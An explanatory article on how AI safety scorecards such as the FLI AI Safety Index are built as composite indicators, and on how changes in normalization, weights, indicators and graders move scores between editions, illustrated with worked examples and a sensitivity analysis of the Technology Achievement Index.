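# Keeping AI Safety Scorecards Comparable When Their Criteria Change

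## What a safety scorecard measures and what can move its scores

An AI safety scorecard is a published rating that combines many measures of how a company or government handles AI into one score or grade. Statisticians call this a composite indicator, and older examples include international rankings of competitiveness and human development. Each measure, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, is called an indicator. Publishers usually group the indicators into domains, give each domain a sub-score, and release a new edition once or twice a year. Many also revise their criteria between editions, so a company's score can change because the company changed or because the criteria did, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

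### Who publishes scorecards and who reads them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine developers letter grades for their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven outside experts judged evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and colleagues at MIT and Princeton, scores companies out of 100 only on what they disclose. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other products run. For SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier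 Safety Frameworks*. These frameworks are policy documents in which a developer sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. The Global Index on Responsible AI rates governments.

These publishers all measure what outsiders can see, rather than directly measuring how likely a company's systems are to cause serious harm. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure. It does not grade companies' spending on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because companies rarely publish it.

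Stelling and colleagues expect four groups to use such assessments: regulators checking whether a company meets its legal duties, investors estimating their exposure to AI risks, businesses that build on someone else's model, and campaigners. The Future of Life Institute also wants to put reputational pressure on the companies being assessed.

These readers need more than a ranking. Some company always comes first, and in July 2026 it was Anthropic, with a C+. A legislator deciding whether voluntary pledges are enough needs to know whether companies' practices are improving, and reputational pressure works poorly if a company that improves cannot count on a higher score. Publishers therefore offer trends as well. The Future of Life Institute presents its largely stable set of indicators as a way to follow each company over time. Journalists also look for trends, as Axios did when it covered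 the July edition in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) put the trend in its title after the average score on the transparency index fell from 58 to 41 in a year. Stanford CRFM notes that the indicators also changed for the first time in that edition of the index.

### From indicators to a grade

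The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It breaks the work into steps. An invented example illustrates each step by scoring two companies, Alder and Birch, on three indicators.

| Indicator | Lowest and highest possible value | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
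| Model releases that outside experts tested beforehand | 0 to 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Items met on a whistleblowing-policy checklist | 0 to 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Top reward for reporting a safety flaw | $0 to $50,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

Scores depend a good deal on which indicators the publisher chooses. Alder would score higher if the publisher dropped the reward indicator, and using two indicators that track nearly the same thing counts it twice. The publisher then gathers evidence from public documents, news reports or a questionnaire, and decides how to handle missing evidence. Next, it converts the evidence into values by rule. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a whistleblowing policy that leaves out contractors meets a checklist item.

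The three values are in different units, and a plain average of the raw numbers would be 1,702 for Alder and 10,020 for Birch, which reflects little except the dollars. Normalization puts them on one scale. The commonest method is min-max:

normalized value = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

With the end points in the table, Alder gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and Birch gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The main alternative is the z-score:

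z = (value − mean of all companies) ÷ standard deviation of all companies

The standard deviation measures how widely the companies' values spread, so a z-score of 1 means one typical spread above the average.

Weighting fixes how much each indicator counts. The share that the formula assigns is the nominal weight, and the OECD handbook treats all weights, equal ones included, as value judgements. (A nominal weight is also a poor guide to an indicator's real pull on the final scores, its main effect, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, found in six well-known indices.) Aggregation then combines the weighted values. For normalized values x₁, x₂, x₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1, the two usual formulas are:

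arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

The same six values give different winners:

| Weights (testing, whistleblowing, reward) | Type of mean | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.53 | Alder |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.55 | Birch |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | geometric | 0.42 | 0.53 | Birch |

If testing and whistleblowing share the remaining weight evenly, the ranking reverses once the reward has more than about 41% of the total weight. The type of mean determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on any indicator raises Alder's score by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, raising the reward from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts Alder from 0.42 to 0.52, while raising testing from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.43. A zero on any one indicator also makes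 the geometric mean zero. This gives publishers a reason to prefer the geometric mean if they think good testing cannot excuse a missing safeguard, but not if they see the indicators as interchangeable evidence of general diligence.

The last step is to convert scores into letter grades. If a C starts at 0.55 and a D at 0.40, then with equal weights and the arithmetic mean, Alder earns a C and Birch a D. If a C starts at 0.50 instead, both earn a C. Real scorecards also have near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's score of 2.28 became a C in the Future of Life Institute table, 0.02 below the 2.3 that stands for a C+ on the American grade scale.

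Some publishers use reviewers' judgment rather than a formula to score companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, giving more weight to the indicators they think most important. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the domain grades into an overall grade. Outsiders can't rerun the scoring, normalization and weighting within a domain, because each reviewer does all three mentally.

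### Which scales hold still between editions

Suppose that a year later both companies have improved on everything. Alder has reached 95%, 18 items and $10,000, and Birch 60%, 12 items and $35,000. With equal weights and the same end points as in the table, Alder's arithmetic mean rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and Birch's from 0.53 to 0.63. The scores reflect the companies' improvement because the end points have not changed.

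Z-scores calculated from each year's data do not show it at all. With only two companies, the better one on any indicator always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. Alder averages +0.33 and Birch −0.33 in both years. Scoring more companies does not fix this, because the mean z-score across all companies is zero by definition. The average would stay the same even if the entire industry improved or gave up on safety. Paruolo and colleagues make the more general point that a fixed scale helps comparison between editions, while z-scores with a shifting mean and spread do not.

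Min-max loses its advantage when the publisher takes the end points from each year's best and worst company. In the two-company example, the leader on each indicator then gets 1 and the other gets 0, so Alder scores 0.67 and Birch 0.33 in both years. A new company can also reverse the ranking. If a third company, Cedar, enters in the first year with no outside testing, no policy and no reward, the minimum on every indicator drops to zero. Alder's score becomes 0.722 and Birch's 0.727, so Cedar's entry alone puts Birch ahead of Alder.

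Fixed end points also cause problems. A reward of $60,000 would score 1.2, and if the publisher caps scores at 1, the scorecard no longer shows improvement beyond that level. If the publisher instead widens the range to fit new extremes, it has to recalculate the old scores, as the OECD handbook points out. To keep z-scores comparable, the handbook suggests using the mean and standard deviation of one reference year throughout. For tracking a trend, keeping the scale fixed matters more than which formula the publisher chooses.

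### What moves a score when the company stands still

Even when the scale stays fixed, the publisher can change the scores of companies that have changed nothing, most clearly by revising the indicators. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators and added two to its Current Harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. A company's longstanding defence contracts, which had not counted before, now did. The additions also reduced the weight of the domain's seven older indicators. If a reviewer weighs all the indicators evenly, each older one falls from 14% of the domain to 11%.

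An indicator can keep its name while its scoring rule becomes stricter. In 2025, Stanford CRFM tightened several indicators so that companies would have to disclose something useful to earn the point. If the whistleblowing checklist began to require coverage for contractors, and Alder lost four of its 16 items as a result, its score would drop from 0.60 to 0.53, the same as Birch's, even though Alder's policy had not changed.

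Scores can also change because some graders are stricter than others. The Future of Life Institute panel gained one new member in 2026, and not every reviewer grades every domain. If four people grade a domain, replacing one with someone a full letter stricter lowers the average by a quarter of a point. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether differences between graders affected the scores in this way.

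The way evidence reaches the graders is harder to judge because companies partly control it. Suppose graders can see Birch's whistleblowing policy only through a questionnaire, and they score missing answers as zero. If Birch stops returning the questionnaire, its score falls from 0.53 to 0.37 even though the policy is still in force. A similar effect may have contributed to xAI's fall from D to F in July 2026. xAI had just failed to return the Future of Life Institute survey for the first time, and returning the survey is itself one of the indicators.

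Companies' participation in scoring has affected transparency index scores in both directions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the scoring process, which accounted for much of that year's rise in scores. These disclosures made the companies more transparent, but they depended on the researchers asking and the companies agreeing to answer. In 2025, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM, and the researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds considerably higher scores among companies that write their own reports and engage more with the researchers.

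A new roster changes ranks and averages on any scale. If the scale is set from that year's data, a new roster also changes individual scores, as it did when Cedar was added. New grade boundaries change the letter grades but not the underlying scores.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Alder is ahead of Birch" is a claim about one edition. It requires the same graders, rules and evidence channels for both companies, but it doesn't need results from earlier editions. It should also hold under other reasonable scoring methods. If one company does at least as well as another on every indicator, no choice of weights can put it behind. Alder and Birch each score higher on some indicators, so their order depends on the weights as much as on the companies. Statisticians use Monte Carlo tests to check such orders, recomputing the scores under thousands of randomly drawn methods. Anthropic's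 first place in July 2026 is hard to dispute because no company had a higher letter grade in any domain, but Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, is less secure.

The claim "Alder improved" compares a company with its own past, so the standard has to be the same at both dates. A higher rank is weak evidence of improvement, since a company can climb two places without changing if two rivals fall below it. Under the heading "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates", the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade also rose, from D to D+, which is better evidence of improvement if the reviewers applied the same standard in both editions.

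The claim that the industry improved requires all of this and also a stable set of companies. If Cedar joins in the second year with a score of zero, the average of the fixed-scale scores falls from 0.57 to 0.44, although both of the original companies improved. A matched comparison avoids this problem by comparing only the companies, indicators or procedures that two editions share. When the comparison is matched on companies, the average rises from 0.57 to 0.66.

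The transparency index added four companies in 2025, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 41. The other nine companies also appeared in 2024, so comparing only their scores across the two years removes the effect of adding companies. Because the indicators were also revised, an analyst would have to match those across years too, and could then begin to separate changes in the method from changes in the companies.

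Matching indicators across editions leaves out new ones. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute singled out the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk in 2026, but the indicator that covers it has no earlier score to match.

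## Testing a ranking: the Technology Achievement Index

*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) uses Monte Carlo runs to test how much the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index depends on its method. Outsiders can rebuild the index because its formula is simple.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Technology Achievement Index in 2001 to show how well countries were creating and using technology. It has eight indicators: patents, royalty receipts, internet hosts, high- and medium-technology exports, telephone lines, electricity use, average years of schooling, and university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering. UNDP took logarithms of the telephone and electricity figures, which shrinks the gaps between the countries with the highest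 figures. It then put every indicator on a min-max scale, from the lowest observed value to the highest, and averaged the eight with equal weights. *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2006) reports that Finland came first with 0.744 and the United States second with 0.733.

### Drawing the method at random

An analyst could change one choice at a time, but the effect of one choice often depends on another. Dropping the patents indicator might matter a great deal under the geometric mean and hardly at all under the arithmetic mean. The OECD handbook, which Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola helped to write, therefore varies everything at once. Each run of its test on the index draws one option for each of five choices:

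| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Indicators | keep all eight, or drop one |
| Normalization | min-max, z-scores or none |
| Aggregation | arithmetic mean, geometric mean or pairwise comparison |
| Weighting scheme | budget allocation, analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt |
| Expert | one of 20 people who supplied weights |

In budget allocation, an expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. In the analytic hierarchy process, the expert compares the importance of indicators two at a time. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting needs no expert, because it gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. The method comes from data envelopment analysis, the DEA in Cherchye and colleagues' title.

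Pairwise comparison adds up the weights of the indicators on which one country is ahead of another, ignoring the size of each lead. Finland beats the United States on four of the eight indicators, so with equal weights the two tie. The method then picks the ranking of all the countries that agrees best with the pairwise results.

For each choice, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 that selects an option. With two equally likely options, any number below 0.5 selects the first. Keeping all eight indicators is one of nine equally likely options, so eight runs in nine leave one out. Some combinations are impossible. The handbook never pairs z-scores with a geometric mean, for instance, because z-scores are negative for countries below the average and a geometric mean needs positive numbers.

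After each run the computer records every country's rank and one figure for the whole table:

average shift = (1 ÷ number of countries) × sum of |official rank − rank in this run|

### How far the ranks moved

The uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary across all the runs. The handbook's first test covered 23 countries with complete data, from Finland in first place to Slovenia in 23rd. On average, a country landed almost three places from its official rank. In some runs with pairwise comparison, the average shift reached nine places. Countries in the middle of the ranking moved most, and those at the top and bottom moved least. The handbook concludes that if experts really disagree this much about how to build the index, it is not a robust measure of technological achievement.

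Changing only the type of aggregation, with equal weights throughout, was enough to move some countries a long way:

| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Norway | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 20 | 22 |

Korea ranks fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean because its results are so uneven. It had 779 patents per million people, more than four times as many as Finland, but only 4.8 internet hosts per thousand people, compared with Finland's 200.2. Korea's patents make up for its lack of hosts under the arithmetic mean, but mostly do not under the geometric mean. Choosing between the two ranks therefore requires deciding whether strength in invention should make up for weakness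 in the spread of technology, which cannot be determined from the data.

### Which choices moved them

Sensitivity analysis divides the spread among the choices that caused it. Let Y be the result of a run, such as Korea's rank, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to split the variance of Y into parts that belong to single choices and parts that arise only from combinations of them. Analysts usually report two indices for each choice:

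first-order index: Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

total index: Sₜᵢ = E[V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

Here V means variance and E means average. To get the first-order index, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at each option in turn, averages Y over all the other choices, and measures how much those averages vary. To get the total index, the analyst fixes every choice except Xᵢ, measures how much Y still varies, and averages the result over all settings of the other choices. The total index therefore includes every interaction involving Xᵢ.

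Suppose a country ranks 8th when a run uses the geometric mean and drops patents, and 4th otherwise. If the four combinations of mean type and keeping or dropping patents are equally likely, the ranks are 4, 4, 4 and 8, and their variance is 3. Averaged over keeping and dropping patents, the country's rank is 4 under the arithmetic mean and 6 under the geometric mean. The variance of those two averages is 1, so the first-order index for the type of mean is 1/3.

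To find the total index for the choice of mean, the analyst switches the mean while holding the indicators fixed. With patents kept, the switch changes nothing. With patents dropped, it moves the country between 4th and 8th, a variance of 4. The average of 0 and 4 is 2, and dividing by the overall variance of 3 gives a total index of 2/3. Dropping patents has the same first-order index, 1/3, and the same total index. The two first-order indices therefore account for 2/3 of the variance. The remaining 1/3 comes from the interaction between the two choices, since the country's rank changes only when patents are dropped and the mean is switched.

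The handbook gives both indices for the average shift in rank. It also reports a second test, which assumed that everyone had agreed to use the arithmetic mean. That test covered 72 countries, some with missing data, so it also varied the method for filling the gaps.

| Choice | First-order, all methods | Total, all methods | First-order, arithmetic mean only | Total, arithmetic mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
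| Aggregation | 0.245 | 0.425 | fixed | fixed |
| Dropping an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Missing data | not varied | not varied | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first test, aggregation had the largest effect on its own. The weighting scheme mattered mainly through its interactions with other choices, since its total index was more than eight times its first-order index of 0.038. An analyst who changed one thing at a time could easily have dismissed it. For example, the Netherlands' typical rank varied from 6th to 16th depending on the combination of weighting and aggregation. It ranked higher under the geometric mean with budget-allocation weights and lower under pairwise comparison with weights from the hierarchy process.

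With the arithmetic mean fixed as the aggregation method, the ranking became much more stable, even though the test had more countries and gaps in the data. One way of filling the gaps gave Malaysia an unrealistic 234 patents per million people, but its rank still hardly depended on which method was used. Weights and experts now have the largest indices in the table, but these are shares of a smaller spread, so the weighting scheme's total index of 0.623 does not mean that it moved countries further than before.

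### The alternatives decide the result

The handbook's two tests of the index led to nearly opposite conclusions, largely because one test allowed three kinds of aggregation and the other allowed only one. Almost any ranking can look solid if its publisher tests only small changes, or arbitrary if a critic includes eccentric methods.

Even the handbook's wider test left out the UN's own equal weights from its three weighting schemes. That is defensible, since Cherchye and colleagues report that none of the 21 people the Joint Research Centre surveyed proposed equal weights. But because the official method was never one of the draws, a gap between a country's official rank and its median rank partly reflects a preference for other weights.

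Cherchye and colleagues used benefit-of-the-doubt weights in every run. With no limits on the weights, eight of the 23 countries got a perfect score, including Singapore, which drew 85% of its score from exports. To rule out such extremes, they required each indicator's share of a country's score to stay within the range the experts had proposed, which for patents was 5% to 20%. Singapore's score fell from 1 to 0.143, the lowest of all. When patents must supply at least 5% of the score, a country with very few of them cannot score highly, however well it does on the other indicators.

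They then varied which experts to include, how tightly to set the limits, and whether to take logarithms. These choices allow 12,582,912 combinations, of which they ran 24,576. Finland, the United States and Sweden stayed at the top. Korea dropped from fifth to a median of 16th, and Singapore from tenth to 23rd. Whether one particular expert was on the panel accounted for 73% of the variance in Korea's score.

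An analyst can use the same runs to test a claim about two countries directly. Korea and Slovenia were 18 places apart in the official ranking, but their simulated scores overlapped heavily. Slovenia had the higher median score, 0.443 to 0.357, yet Korea scored higher in 61% of the runs. The analyst has to compare the two scores within each run, because comparing the medians would have given the wrong impression of which country usually scored higher.

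Software has made the calculations easy. SIMLAB, a free program, and COINr, a package for the statistical language R, both estimate the two Sobol' indices. In *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of the COINr guide, 100 runs of an index with 49 indicators and 51 countries took 37 seconds. COINr can also vary every weight at random, for example by up to 25% either way, which is useful when a publisher is fairly sure of its weights but not their exact values.

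Choosing the alternatives still takes judgment. The guide advises including only those that fit the purpose of the index. Replacing values with ranks, for example, reduces the influence of outliers but hides exceptional performance, so it is a fair alternative only if exceptional performance should not count. The guide also warns that nobody can vary every assumption, so the measured uncertainty is a lower bound on the true uncertainty.

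### Why a weight does not measure importance

Varying the weights shows whether they affect the ranking, but not how much each indicator contributes to it. The telephone and electricity indicators together had a quarter of the weight in the Technology Achievement Index. When the OECD handbook dropped both, 18 of the 23 countries kept their rank and none moved more than two places.

Paruolo and colleagues use an indicator's main effect to measure how much it actually influences the final score. The formula is the same as for the first-order index, with Y as the final score and Xᵢ as an indicator, but now the method is fixed and the countries vary. A main effect of 0.8 means that holding the indicator fixed would on average remove 80% of the variance in final scores. If the relationship between indicator and score is linear, the main effect equals their squared correlation, R².

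They illustrate the problem with a dean who averages three measures of her staff: publications, teaching, and a combination of office hours and administrative work. Each has a weight of one third. The measures are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The variance of the average is (7 + 1 + 1) ÷ 9 = 1, and the squared correlations with it are:

publications: R² = (7 ÷ 3)² ÷ (7 × 1) = 7/9 ≈ 0.778

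teaching, and likewise administration: R² = (1 ÷ 3)² ÷ (1 × 1) = 1/9 ≈ 0.111

The paper prints 0.016 for the smaller figure. This must be an error, because the main effects of uncorrelated measures in an average add up to 1. With that corrected, publications still have seven times the influence of teaching under a formula that appears to treat them equally.

The dean can remove this imbalance by standardizing the measures, so that each has a variance of 1. Correlation can still upset her plan. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the results are:

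publications: R² = 1 ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.227

teaching, and likewise administration: R² = (1 + 0.7)² ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.657

Someone who does well on teaching now tends to do well on administration too, so the two measures reinforce each other, and teaching has about three times the influence of publications. A safety scorecard can have both problems. A domain in which all companies score about the same barely affects their order, however heavy its weight, and several indicators that rise and fall together can outweigh a more important one that doesn't move with the others.

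Adjusting the weights can restore the balance but may look unfair. *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes a dean whose formula combines only teaching hours and publications. With equal weights, R² is 0.08 for teaching and 0.83 for publications, so she changes the weights to 0.7 for teaching and 0.3 for publications. By the paper's figures, this gives the two nearly equal influence, at about 0.43 and 0.42. A professor then sees the formula and complains that the department disregards publishing.

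In a weighted average, the weights set exchange rates between measures, although the professor, like most readers, treats them as showing each measure's importance. With weights of 0.7 on teaching hours and 0.3 on publications, one more hour of teaching makes up for the loss of 2.33 publications, regardless of the variances and correlations. A publisher can meaningfully choose that rate, but it doesn't measure how much teaching or publications shape the ranking.

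Real university rankings have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues examined the 2008 editions of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Academic Ranking of World Universities. They rescaled the main effects to add up to 1 to compare them with the weights. In the *Times Higher* ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but a main effect of only 9%. Surveys of academics and recruiters together had 50% of the total weight but more than 60% of the main effects. The Shanghai ranking came somewhat closer to its declared weights, although indicators weighted at 10% and 20% all had main effects between 14% and 19%.

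Better weights would not necessarily have helped. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each indicator the importance its publisher had declared. For both university rankings, some of those weights would have to be negative, so a university would lose points for doing better on an indicator. Because of correlations in the data, no weighted average could match the declared importance without negative weights. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that publishers report main effects alongside the weights, or leave domains separate when strength in one tends to go with weakness in another.

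### What a stable ranking leaves open

A ranking can pass a robustness test and still measure the wrong thing. In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) tested the robustness of the same two university rankings by varying the indicators, weights and aggregation. According to Paruolo and colleagues, the official rank fell outside the 99% confidence interval around the university's median simulated rank for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the *Times Higher* ranking. The Shanghai ranking's top five were robust, but the University of California, San Francisco, officially 18th, could have ranked anywhere from 6th to 100th.

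Much of the Shanghai ranking's greater stability probably comes from the correlation between its indicators, which averages 0.68, compared with 0.24 in the *Times Higher* ranking. When the indicators put universities in roughly the same order, changing the weights cannot alter that order much. But indicators can agree without being good evidence of what a reader wants to know. The Shanghai ranking's only indicator about students is the number of alumni who have won a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal, from which an applicant can learn little about the teaching. Similarly, if every indicator in a safety scorecard depended on how much a company publishes, the ranking could be very stable but reveal little about safety. The OECD handbook acknowledges that its statistical analysis cannot determine whether the Technology Achievement Index captures technological achievement.

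A test on one edition also can't support a claim about a trend. Normalization had almost no effect on ranks in the handbook's tests, but it can hide progress altogether, as it did for Alder and Birch. The UN took its end points for normalization from the observed data. To study change, an analyst first needs comparable figures for several years. Ali's *Technological Achievements and Economic Development* provides such figures, using a version of the index calculated for 100 economies from 1995 to 2015.

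The analyst could then compare one country's scores at two dates, in the same way as Korea's and Slovenia's. Each run would draw one method, apply it to both years and record the change in score. If the score rose in nearly every run, the improvement would not depend on which of these methods was used. If the publisher has revised the indicators, the analyst must first match them across the two editions or re-score one edition under the other's criteria.

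## The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Index began in December 2024 with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which graded six companies. Three more editions followed, and at the start of December 2026 the institute's website listed none later than July 2026. Every edition has six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

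| | December 2024 | July 2025 (Summer) | December 2025 (Winter) | July 2026 (Summer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Domains | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Panel members | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies returning the survey | few | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Grading scale | A+ to F | A+ to F | A+ to F | A+ to F |

The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) lists 33 indicators, but the institute's two-page summary of the same edition gives 34. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in the survey. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned it in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that December. In July 2026, Meta returned it but xAI did not.

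| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
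| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

### From reviewers' grades to a company's score

For each domain, reviewers receive a sheet that lists the evidence on every company by indicator, with a fixed description of what each grade requires. They give each company one letter grade for the whole domain. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages each company's numbers within each domain and then across the six domains. OpenAI's overall average in December 2025 was (3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) ÷ 6 = 2.31.

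No formula fixes how much each indicator counts within a domain, so two reviewers can follow the rules and still give the same company different grades. Suppose a company deserves a B on eight of the nine indicators in Current Harms and an F on the ninth, its record on serious incidents. A reviewer who weighs all nine equally gets 2.67, a C+. A reviewer who thinks incidents matter as much as the other eight combined gets 1.5, a D+.

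Reviewers can also weigh an indicator for one company but not for another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work, one of its two new indicators, only for Anthropic. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships.

The domains count equally, so an indicator counts for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in Existential Safety makes up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1.7%.

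Reviewers grade only the domains that suit their expertise, and in December 2025 the institute required at least three graders per domain. Because the graders differ, comparisons between domains are less reliable than comparisons between companies within one domain. Existential Safety has the lowest grades in the index, and some of the difference could come from stricter reviewers choosing to grade it.

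### The July 2026 ranking under other weights

The July 2026 report gives domain results only as letters:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
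| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) printed domain scores to two decimals, which show that the institute never rounds a score up to the next letter grade. DeepSeek's 1.67 in Current Harms, for example, became a D+, although a C- starts at 1.7. A C therefore covers scores from 2.00 to 2.29, a C+ from 2.30 to 2.69, and an F from 0 to 0.69.

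If each letter grade in the July 2026 table stands for the lowest score in its band, then in all six domains Anthropic scores at least as high as OpenAI, OpenAI at least as high as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind higher than Meta. No choice of weights can therefore reverse the order of these four companies, although counting only Risk Assessment would tie the top three.

Reweighting has slightly more room to change the ranking where companies share a letter grade, because their scores can still differ. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads there. The lead cannot exceed 0.4, the width of a C+. Even with a lead that large, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the total weight, up from 17% now, to put OpenAI first if the other domains shared the rest equally. Google DeepMind may also be ahead of OpenAI in Current Harms, as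 it was by 0.33 in December 2025. That domain would need about 55% of the weight to put Google DeepMind second.

The evidence for ranking Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.01, is far weaker. Their letter grades are the same in five domains, and in the sixth, Governance and Accountability, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. The letter grades alone would therefore put Alibaba Cloud ahead, whatever the weights. Z.ai's lead comes entirely from the decimal scores behind the letters.

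One reviewer's small change of opinion could erase Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave Z.ai a D- instead of a D, its overall score would fall by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01. A small change in the weights could also erase the lead. For instance, if Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.3 in governance, raising that domain's weight from 17% to 20% would put the company ahead overall.

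### Arrows and grade boundaries

The July 2026 scorecard has a trend row that shows each company's previous grade, with an arrow if the letter has changed. The arrows match the changes in letter grades but are a poor guide to changes in the underlying scores. The last column of the table rounds each score to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down.

| Company | Change in score | Published grades | Grades by nearest letter |
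|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | C+ to C+ | B- to B- |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | C+ to C | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | C to C | C to C |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | D to D- | D to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | D- to D- | D to D |
| xAI | −0.52 | D to F | D+ to D- |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | D to F | D to D- |

OpenAI gets a downward arrow for a 0.03 drop in its score. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as much, but neither gets a downward arrow. DeepSeek gets the same arrow as OpenAI, though its score fell by 0.55.

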